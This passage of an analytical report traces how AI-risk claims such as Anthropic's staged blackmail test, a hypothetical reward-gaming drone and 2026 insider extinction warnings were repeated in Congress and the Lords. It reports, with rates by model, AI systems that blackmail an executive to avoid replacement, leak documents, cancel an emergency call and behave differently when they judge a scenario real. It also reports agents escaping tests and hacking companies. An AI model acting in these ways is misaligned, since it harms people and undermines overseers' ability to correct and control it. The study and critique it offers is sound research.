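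The quick denial probably helped. The Air Force knew whether it had run the simulation, so it could settle the matter in a sentence, and any congressional aide who looked up the story after 2 June would have found the denial. No organisation can settle a claim about superintelligence in the same way.

### What the drone story supports

Hamilton stood by the lesson. He told the society, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to," because he considered the outcome plausible anyway.

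A scoring example shows what he meant. Suppose there are ten missile sites, the drone earns a point for each one it destroys, and the operator forbids three of the attacks. An obedient drone scores 7. If the drone may attack whenever it hears no objection, it can score 10 by killing the operator first. A 5-point penalty for killing the operator reduces that score to 5, so obedience becomes the better choice. But destroying the communication tower carries no penalty, so the drone can still score 10 that way.

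The result depends on letting the drone attack unless the operator objects. If it needed a "yes" before each attack, killing the operator would leave it with no points. Its designers could also award points for obeying a "no". A better rule would fix the drone, as it would have fixed the Paris dog that Michael Osborne described to MPs, but not an agent that takes control of the reward itself.

The story is a sound warning about careless scoring, and a legislator could fairly have used it to ask the Pentagon whether its drones treat silence as permission. It is not evidence about how any AI system has behaved. A real simulation would have had to include an operator and a tower that the drone could attack, and the drone would have had to learn that attacking them raised its score. Hamilton was wrong to think that nobody would need to run it, because a thought experiment can identify an incentive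 but cannot show whether training would produce a drone that acts on it.

### Sixteen models at a fictional company

Anthropic made its blackmail test public in May 2025, in the system card for its Claude 4 models, which describes how the company tested them. Willison quotes the passage in *Agentic Misalignment*. The testers gave Claude Opus 4 emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it with another system and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair.

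Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June, extended the test to 16 models from several companies. Each model played an email assistant at an invented firm and could send messages without human approval. In the main version, the researchers told the model that its goal was to serve American interests. The model then read that the firm was adopting a more global outlook and would replace it that day with a system that shared this outlook. It also read that the executive in charge was having an affair, though nobody told it to threaten him.

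The researchers also tested the two pressures separately. In one version, the model had no assigned goal and was going to be replaced by a model with the same priorities. In another, it faced no replacement, but its goal conflicted with the firm's, and it could leak confidential documents to a supposed rival. They ran each version 100 times per model. The table gives the results for seven of the 16 models.

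| Model | Blackmail: replacement and conflicting goal | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

The median blackmail rate across all 16 models was 79 per cent in the main version and about 32 per cent when the models faced only replacement. GPT-4.1's blackmail depended entirely on its assigned goal. Describing the whole result as machines fighting for survival is therefore misleading, although Claude Opus 4 usually blackmailed even without a goal to protect.

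When the researchers removed both pressures, no model blackmailed anyone, and there was only one leak. This comparison is the most informative part of the design because it shows that the pressures, not just the discovery of a secret, caused the behaviour.

Anthropic also tried a scenario that it called "extremely contrived", in which the executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen and the model could cancel the call for help. The researchers reported results for ten models, after excluding those that seemed to have misunderstood the situation. Seven of the ten cancelled the call more than half the time.

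The researchers disclosed that they had written the emails to imply that only blackmail would work, for instance by making the rest of the board unreachable. They had also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They knew of no case of this behaviour in real use, and wrote that current systems preferred ethical ways of reaching their goals when such ways were available.

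### From the headlines to Congress and the Lords

VentureBeat's headline used a blackmail rate of "up to 96%", the highest figure from the most provocative version of the test. The article explained that the companies were simulated, but also described the models as willing to "actively sabotage their employers". Fortune (2025) called the scenarios fictional and reported Anthropic's point that the researchers had limited the models' choices. Unlike many of the reporters who covered the drone, neither outlet presented a scenario as a real event.

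On 25 June 2025 the story reached a House committee on competition with China. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened the hearing with a clip from *The Matrix*, according to thezvi in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, later questioned Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about an item in Clark's newsletter. In the transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), Dunn first calls the system ChatGPT and then Claude, and says that it "attempted to blackmail the chief engineer". He was probably retelling the May test, because that version involved an engineer and the June version involved an executive.

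Dunn interrupted himself to stress that "it was an experiment". He did not mention that the testers had set up the experiment to make blackmail look like the model's best option, and he may not have known. He then worried that "my computer could turn on me" and use his banking data, and asked Clark whether he should be concerned.

Clark told Dunn not to worry, because American companies do this research and publish it. That is a reason to expect warnings about dangerous behaviour, but not to assume the behaviour won't occur. Clark was well placed to supply the missing context. He could have explained that the models behaved well when nothing threatened them, or that the danger came from giving an AI system both private information and the freedom to act on it.

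Clark then turned to China, telling Dunn that "you won't know about it if it occurs in Chinese models". Anthropic had just published results for two Chinese models. In the main version of the test, DeepSeek-R1 resorted to blackmail in 79 per cent of runs and Alibaba's Qwen3 in 9 per cent. Clark may have meant that Chinese companies would not publish such findings, but Dunn could easily have concluded that nobody outside China was able to check. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could behave normally for months before changing. When Clark said that developers could build such hidden behaviour into a model, and that an Anthropic team would need about a month to check one model for it, Dunn replied that he was "not sure" he felt "a lot better".

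The example reached the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, in a debate on keeping advanced AI controllable. Lord Fairfax, who had called the debate, thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech. Lord Goldsmith then said that people had already had "a glimpse of what losing control looks like" (Hansard, 2026). His example was an Anthropic system that, "in an experiment", had tried to blackmail its managing engineer after learning that it would be shut down. He then supported a ban on developing superintelligence until people know how to control it.

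Like Dunn, Goldsmith kept the word "experiment" and left out how the testers built it. He also added an interpretation that the test does not support. The researchers could stop the model at any time, so nobody lost control. The test would not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, or even the broader one in the EU's code of practice. Goldsmith's claim would have been easier to defend if he had called the test an example of a model *trying* to prevent its replacement.

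Fairfax's own evidence was weaker. He told the Lords that superintelligent machines "simply would not allow us to pull the plug out" and recommended the film *Ex Machina*, in which this happens.

No bill appears to cite the blackmail test. California's SB 53, which became law three months after Dunn's question, handles the difference between a staged test and a real event well. It requires deceptive models to be reported, but not when the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

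### Are staged tests rigged?

Critics of such tests object that researchers build them to produce alarming behaviour, and Anthropic's account of its own methods gives them good evidence. If researchers keep rewriting a scenario until a model misbehaves, the final rate of misbehaviour partly reflects their persistence. The scenario may also have matched a plot familiar from the models' training data. An affair, a secret plan and a five o'clock deadline in one inbox resemble a thriller more than an ordinary day at work, and a model trained on human writing can predict what usually comes next.

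Anthropic has a strong reply to the point about rewriting. Its researchers tuned the prompts only on Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, then gave the same scenario to 14 other models. Most of those, including models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, also resorted to blackmail at high rates.

The evidence on whether the models identified the scenario as fictional is harder to interpret. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4 to assess, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. In 500 runs, it classified the situation as a test 65 per cent of the time and as real 21 per cent of the time, and gave no classification in the rest. It attempted blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs it classified as real, compared with 6.5 per cent of those it classified as a test. Anthropic concluded that staged tests might underestimate the problem.

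That may be right, but the model generated the verdicts itself, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Some runs may have been heading towards blackmail for another reason, and the model may have labelled the situation real to match. Anthropic also warned that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Asking whether the situation was real does seem to have greatly changed the model's behaviour. Even if it attempted blackmail in every run without a verdict, the overall rate would have been about 30 per cent, far below the 86 or 96 per cent in the versions that did not ask.

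Defenders argue that staging is the only practical way to find a rare failure before it does damage. Suppose one work session in 10 million puts an AI agent in a situation like the one at the fictional company, and the agent then attempts blackmail 80 per cent of the time. A company that watched 10,000 ordinary sessions would have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of seeing a blackmail attempt. If customers ran 100 million sessions a day, there would be about eight attempts a day. Engineers crash-test cars for the same reason, and people don't treat the results as a measure of how often drivers crash.

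The same example also shows where the critics are right. The number of blackmail attempts depends on how often the situation arises as well as on how the model responds, and Anthropic measured only the response. It thought its exact scenarios were unlikely to occur, but nobody knows how common similar situations are. A politician who quotes 96 per cent as the chance of an AI system blackmailing its user leaves out how often the situation arises. The figure also comes from a 2025 model and is a poor guide to current ones. Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) describes real incidents, disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, in which AI agents escaped from security tests and hacked into other companies' systems. Those agents did not, however, blackmail anyone to avoid replacement.

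The test does support a narrower but still worrying claim. In mid-2025, models from several leading companies would sometimes knowingly harm a person when that seemed the only way to protect a goal or their position, and their safety training did not reliably stop them. Plain instructions helped, but not enough. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent.

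That would have given Dunn a more useful answer than the one he received. An ordinary computer was not going to turn against him, but he could reasonably worry about an AI agent that could read his email and bank statements and send messages without asking him first. Anthropic itself advised caution about giving models that combination of access and freedom.

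## The September 2026 extinction warnings in Washington

I. J. Good's argument about superintelligence took 51 years to reach a White House report. In September 2026, members of Congress called for action within two days of an AI researcher's warning about extinction. Three weeks after the warning, President Trump and AI companies signed an agreement about "Super Intelligence". Many members of Congress were clearly responding to the warning, but it is much harder to establish whether Trump was.

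### What the researchers said

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September and announced it on X that evening. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that AI developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

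Coxon was describing what developers believe, and he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of the risk of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" as more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, not a company forecast.

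Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on AI oversight, also agreed with Coxon. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity. On 9 September, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board and gave a conditional warning, which Axios quoted.

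| Who | What could happen | Probability | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | None given | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Over 10% | Within ten years |
| Marks | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | None given | Possibly in the next few years |
| Christiano | People permanently lose control, and then "most people could die" | He expects the loss of control if developers build superintelligence without better alignment | None given |

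The deadlines are easy to confuse. Hubinger's ten years run until September 2036. If a 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over that period, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Axios nevertheless introduced Coxon, Hubinger and Marks together as warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Two days later, Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) described the warning as being about what could happen "in the next decade", which fits Hubinger better than Coxon.

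Coxon also gave *The Wall Street Journal* a much earlier date for a loss of control, which would not necessarily mean extinction. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* reports him saying that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027.

### The argument behind the warning

Coxon's argument was mainly about competition. He said that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but continue because they think no rival would be as responsible. For example, two companies might each believe that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if they build superintelligence first and 15 per cent if their rival does. Each could then justify racing as a way to reduce the risk as long as the other keeps going, even if both would prefer that nobody built it. Coxon concluded that private companies should not be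 making this decision alone.

This explains why worried people might keep building a dangerous technology, but not why the technology would kill anyone. Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", but in the widely quoted parts of his post he did not explain why they would use that power against people. Omohundro and Cohen had each offered a reason, but neither reason circulated with the post, so most readers had to rely on the speakers' authority.

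Marks gave reasons that outsiders could at least partly check. He wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that models from several developers had recently hacked out of tests and into real companies without anyone asking them to. The July incidents are good evidence that developers do not reliably control their systems, but much weaker evidence about extinction, which would require far more capable systems that people could not stop.

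In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had named no project to shut down, released no documents and proposed no law. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News wrote that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic", because he had revealed nothing secret about them. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make companies skip steps. His statement that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic "is acting responsibly" seems to mean that he considered joining the race itself irresponsible. Otherwise, it would be hard to reconcile with what he told Axios.

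The claim changed again as people repeated it. A headline by the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recast the employees' warning as a threat by their employer. The OECD's incident database logged the resignation under the title *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), although the only events were a man's resignation and his explanation for it.

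### Why this warning spread

Earlier resignations had attracted far less attention than Coxon's, whose post passed 110 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Some reports, including *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), treated views of Coxon's post as a count of people, but one person can view a post several times.

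Coxon's authority as an insider cannot explain the difference by itself, since Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, were far more eminent when they left their companies. The support from colleagues still at Anthropic was more unusual. Hubinger was harder for a sceptic to dismiss than Coxon, a former employee who could be called disillusioned, because he was describing the state of his own work.

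Recent events had also made the warning easier to believe. Forlini thinks the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gave the public a concrete example of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Nolan reports that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models and said it had begun training a much more powerful one.

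Lichtenberg puts more weight on public anger about data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64 per cent of respondents did not think it was good to build them rapidly, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity prices.

None of this was new in September. In July, after the first reported escape, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, yet the letter caused no comparable alarm. The phrase "deliberately pacing" needs more explanation than "kill us all".

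Chance may have mattered as well. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it. A cascade can spread true or false claims, so 110 million views are not evidence about the risk.

### The campaigns before September

Campaigners had spent years preparing politicians for such a claim. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI writes that most lawmakers it reaches have never heard the problem explained plainly, and that a single honest conversation is often enough to win them over. The group is describing its own success in a document about its budget, but its briefing records at least establish that many such conversations took place.

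Funders worried about existential risk had also sent money to Washington. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group in the Horizon fellowship, which places technology specialists in government. It also spent tens of millions of dollars on AI and biosecurity researchers at RAND, CSET and other think tanks.

By 2026 the campaign was aimed at the public and both parties. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a drive to persuade ordinary people that superintelligence could end civilisation. Jeffrey Ladish, who launched the non-profit Palisade Research, had appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders. In May, more than 60 figures loyal to Trump, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter from the group Humans First. They asked Trump to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before companies released them. The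 Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traces the group's origins partly to effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. It also reports that some Trump allies suspected the group was a front for wealthy donors.

The campaigns help explain who was ready to respond when Coxon posted. Sanders and Bannon had already taken a position, and on 15 September they appeared at the same event in Washington to call for a slowdown. Coxon was due to join them, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The campaigns do not explain why his post spread so much further than their own material.

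### Whether the warnings served the companies

Anthropic was preparing to go public, reportedly as early as mid-October and at a valuation of nearly $2 trillion. Critics argued that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, which raises the companies' value, and to encourage rules that favor large established firms.

Coxon replied that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, though he still held equity in OpenAI and could be sincere but wrong. It isn't evidence about the motives of Hubinger and Marks, who still worked for Anthropic. But telling investors that a company has no plan for controlling its future products would be a strange way to promote it a few weeks before a share sale.

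Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, made a better argument about company interests, based on what executives did after the post spread. That weekend, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying that the industry should slow down and suggesting that the largest firms be allowed to coordinate. Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale beyond the end of the year, citing safety. Wimbish and Dayen noted how fast both companies were spending investors' money and suggested that this could be the real reason for a slowdown. They called the companies' plans for a joint standards body "cartelization".

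A company might do all of these things because it feared its own technology, or because it wanted weaker competition and more time to fix its finances, so the executives' actions do not settle which motive they had. Those actions still give legislators a reason to be careful about letting competitors agree on how fast to work, even if the danger is real.

### The response in Congress

By 11 September, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to Solender. Among Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports that Cruz pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks".

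Members attached the warning to several quite different proposals. The September warnings brought new attention to the most detailed one, but they cannot have inspired it, because Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had introduced the bill on 23 July. The draft of the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped 13 July, eight weeks before Coxon's post. In August, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Lieu's office, cited the hacks by AI agents as the reason for urgency.

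The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do this to a system that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) lists loss of control among the emergencies that would justify an order. A company could pay up to $2 million a day for having no switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

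A switch would be useful in incidents like those in July, where the companies still ran the systems that misbehaved. It would not stop a model that had copied itself to a machine nobody knew about, as Cohen told an MP who asked in 2023 about pulling the plug. Hubinger also feared systems that people do not know how to align, and a company has to notice a problem before using the switch.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had a plan much closer to Coxon's complaint about a race. They said they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. *AI 185 preference cascade*, a weekly news round-up on the forum LessWrong, reported that they had already introduced it, but Solender was still quoting the word "soon" a day later. Sanders based his case on the developers' own beliefs, saying that even they "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity".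 He left out Hubinger's percentage and both deadlines, which made the statement vaguer but easier to defend.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, which Lieu had also suggested privately to House Democratic leaders. Some members disliked the idea because it could take work away from existing committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to pursue it if his party won the majority.

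Representative Greg Landsman, a Democrat from Ohio, called regulating AI "so straightforward" compared with fixing the national debt, and said that everyone wanted it, including the industry. But a shutdown switch, a ban, a committee and Amodei's request for permission to coordinate would all have very different effects. As with the extinction statement of 2023, people could agree that the danger deserved action without agreeing on what to do.

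Others doubted the need to hurry. Moran, who had co-sponsored the kill switch measure, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". A senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The same lawmaker supported a select committee because it would save the lawmaker's staff from having to learn about AI.

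Republican leaders controlled both chambers and gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent. The House had only four working days left before the elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) reported criticism of Congress for ignoring the warnings. Many Democrats talked about what they would do in 2027 if they won.

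### From "hoax" to an accord

Trump said on 10 September that he was not concerned. Four days later he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Oliphant's *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead* (2026) described Washington as at odds with the president. On 23 September, Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the administration had also attacked effective altruism for promoting "doom", and that critics called the attack a distraction from the public's growing concern.

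Six days after that report, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 4 October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House added deadlines on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) lists six companies that had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

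An executive order signed on the same day as the accord told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The term has that broad meaning in the accord's title, so the title does not show that the White House had accepted the researchers' concern about superintelligence. The order did not change AI's legal definition, but it makes public debate more confusing. A voter who hears that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence could now reasonably think he wants to ban chatbots.

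The dated commitments address part of Coxon's warning. He feared that companies under pressure would skip oversight steps, and an outside auditor might catch this. But the requirement to have a safety team would have changed nothing at Anthropic, because the head of such a team there had given the warning about having no plan. None of the three measures limits how powerful a system a company may build or how fast, or requires the company to solve alignment first. The White House asked for more safety work and for someone to check it, although Coxon and Hubinger had said that existing safety work was not on track to solve the problem.

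The accord came exactly three weeks after Coxon's post, which fits the idea that the warnings produced it, but other explanations fit too. The July hacks gave any government a reason to want outside checks, whatever it thought about extinction. The companies were already working on their own standards body, and voluntary auditing is closer to that plan than to a pause. Trump's supporters had asked him in May for government approval of new models, which would have been stricter than the accord. He could also have signed it while still believing that extinction was a hoax, because auditors are useful against ordinary failures.

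The elections on 3 November were another motive. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. An agreement with AI companies five weeks before the vote let the White House say it was doing something about an unpopular industry. But officials set deadlines a month after the vote rather than letting the accord lapse, which suggests the election was not their only reason for it. Dated drafts of the accord would be much better evidence of what prompted it than these inferences.

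Trump's later remarks do not suggest that the warnings changed his mind. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) had reported in October that patience with the people giving the warnings was running out.

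### The bills after the elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, AI did not decide many races, but strong legislation became much more likely.

Neither the kill switch bill nor the Sanders–Casar ban appears to have come to a vote by early December. Any bill not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, so Lieu and Moran would have to reintroduce theirs. The new majority can schedule hearings, create Gallego's committee and pass bills that Johnson would not have brought to the floor. Those bills will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

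## What was lost and what was added across the cases

All seven claims changed as people repeated them. The table lists the official text closest to each claim, if there was one, whether or not the claim influenced it.

| Claim | Original source | Type of support | Main carrier | Official document | Lost | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Good, Bostrom and Omohundro, 1965–2008 | Conditional argument | Hawking and colleagues' 2014 article | Commons committee report, 2016 | The premises, including Good's condition about docility | Hawking's reputation |
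| Reward-seeking agents | Cohen and colleagues, 2022 | Argument from six assumptions | Cohen and Osborne, as witnesses | Commons committee reports, 2023 and 2024 | The assumptions, and the limit to long-term planning agents | DeepMind's name in the press, national security in the 2023 report |
| "Half of AI researchers" | AI Impacts' survey, 2022 | Expert judgement | Harris, Raskin and Tegmark | None known | The 162 answers, and disempowerment as an alternative to extinction | Comparisons with a plane and an asteroid |
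| Extinction statement | Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Expert judgement, without reasons | Von der Leyen and Bengio | Speech to the European Parliament, then EU and US state texts on loss of control | The word "extinction" | Definitions, casualty thresholds and duties for companies |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Drug company's demonstration, 2022; MIT exercise, 2023 | Computer predictions and a classroom exercise | Ekins and Amodei | Biden's executive order, 2023 | The fact that software had only predicted toxicity, and the lack of a comparison group | A deadline of two to three years |
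| Drone and blackmail | Hamilton's talk, 2023; Anthropic's test, 2025 | Thought experiment and staged test | The press, then Dunn and Lord Goldsmith | None known for the drone; House and Lords transcripts for the blackmail | The fact that the drone was imaginary, and how testers set up the blackmail | A "test" by the Air Force, and a "glimpse" of losing control |
| September 2026 warnings | Coxon's post and Hubinger's estimate | Insiders' judgement | Members of Congress | Bills and statements; possibly the White House accord | Hubinger's percentage and the different deadlines | Bills that their sponsors had planned before the warnings |

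### People drop conditions more often than numbers

In six of the seven cases, people who repeated the claim changed its meaning by leaving out conditions or details. The extinction statement is an exception only because its organisers removed the conditions before anyone could repeat it. The White House report of October 2016 did better than the other official texts because it described the intelligence explosion, which the Commons committee left out of its own report, published the same day.

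Probabilities do not fit the pattern so well. Sanders left out Hubinger's figure but had quoted Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent a few months earlier. Blackwood repeated Cotton-Barratt's 10 per cent to the next witness, and reporters repeated the 40,000 molecules and the 96 per cent blackmail rate. People kept these numbers but dropped the details readers need to interpret them, such as who answered a survey or what counted as toxic.

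Mistakes can also make a claim less alarming. Opinio Juris' *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) cites "a famous 2022 survey" in which many people put the existential threat from AI "as high as 10%". AI Impacts had counted those who answered 10 per cent *or more*, so the new wording turned a minimum into a maximum.

### Prestige, deadlines and nuclear weapons

In four cases, people gave a claim a more prestigious source when they repeated it. The Commons committee quoted Hawking and his co-authors instead of the papers on superintelligence. Headline writers credited Cohen's argument to Google, and reporters attributed Hamilton's story to the Air Force. Harari, Harris and Raskin described conference authors as people behind the leading AI companies. The extinction statement and the September warnings had prestige from the start, because their force came mainly from who was speaking.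 In the weapons case, Amodei's position as head of an AI company partly made up for the test results he did not give the senators.

Deadlines appeared or moved closer in three cases. Blumenthal shortened Amodei's two to three years to two, Verdict said society had two years to save the world, and Axios moved Hubinger's ten-year estimate into this decade. Members of the European Parliament did the opposite with superintelligence, replacing "a few decades" with "the long term". Nobody seems to have added a deadline to the reward paper, the survey figure or the staged tests.

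Most comparisons with nuclear weapons came from people warning about AI. Musk made one in 2014, Osborne made one to MPs, and the extinction statement contains one. The Sanders–Casar bill would write the comparison into law. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* reports penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The survey's promoters used planes and asteroids instead, and the drone story drew references to *Terminator*. Biden's order named nuclear weapons as something AI might help people build, not as an analogy.

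### What happened to the remedies

Politicians replaced a narrow technical remedy with a more general one in only two cases. Cohen wanted rules for one class of algorithm, but the MPs recommended checking the outputs of AI systems. Anthropic advised caution about giving a model both private information and the freedom to act on it, but Lord Goldsmith used Anthropic's test to support a ban on superintelligence.

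In the weapons case, by contrast, the proposed remedy also appeared in policy. The MIT paper recommended that orders for synthetic DNA be screened, and Biden's executive order included a screening framework. The extinction statement proposed no remedy, but legislators later wrote detailed duties. The survey proposed no remedy either, and the early papers on superintelligence offered little that legislators could use.

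Coxon did not propose a law either, so members of Congress used his warning to promote their own. Senator Bernie Sanders's office had announced his and Casar's proposed ban on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. But another bill may have begun with Coxon. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relayed a Semafor report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill "motivated largely" by his resignation. The report relied on anonymous sources, but it is better evidence of influence than timing alone. Klobuchar's description of the bill's contents, "commonsense guardrails", was very general.

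The White House accord is also general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, all familiar in banking. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Official caution is usually vaguer

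In most of the cases that produced an official text, the text was more cautious than the press. The Commons committee wrote that "some people think" AI is a major threat to human life, and California's legislators wrote that "there is concern" about catastrophic risks. Biden's order required companies to report test results but did not forecast an attack. Politicians were less careful when speaking. Von der Leyen presented the extinction statement as evidence of real threats, and Blumenthal went beyond what Amodei had told him.

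However, the written texts rarely restored the papers' own qualifications. A reader can learn from the phrase "some people think" that others disagree, but not that Cohen's argument applies only to agents that plan over the long term. The specific qualification is more useful because an engineer can check whether a system plans that way.

The Sanders–Casar bill is the clearest exception to official caution. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, gives two definitions of the systems the bill would ban. One covers AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, which is a much lower bar than far outperforming them at nearly everything. The other covers AI capable enough to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Under that definition, the government would have to show only that a system could do this, not that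 it was likely to try. But officials would need a test for an ability that nobody has seen an AI system use.

### Authors who cut their own qualifications

Some of these changes came from the people who made the claims, not from journalists or politicians. Omohundro reduced his own argument to one sentence that left out its limit to advanced systems. The MIT paper states its doubts in the body but uses a confident "will" in the abstract. Amodei went from "a substantial risk" to "likely" in one afternoon, and Cohen told MPs about the bear without listing his six assumptions. Hamilton described an imaginary experiment as if the Air Force had run it.

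Research on health news suggests that this is quite normal. In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. For example, if a paper reported that wine drinkers have higher rates of cancer, a press release saying that wine increases the risk of cancer would count as exaggerated.

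| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases with it | Share of news with it, if the release had it | Share of news with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice than in the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal or laboratory results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Based on the number of stories in each group, about seven in ten of the stories that exaggerated a causal claim followed a press release that had already exaggerated it. Universities usually involve the researchers in writing these releases, so the researchers had probably seen many of the exaggerations.

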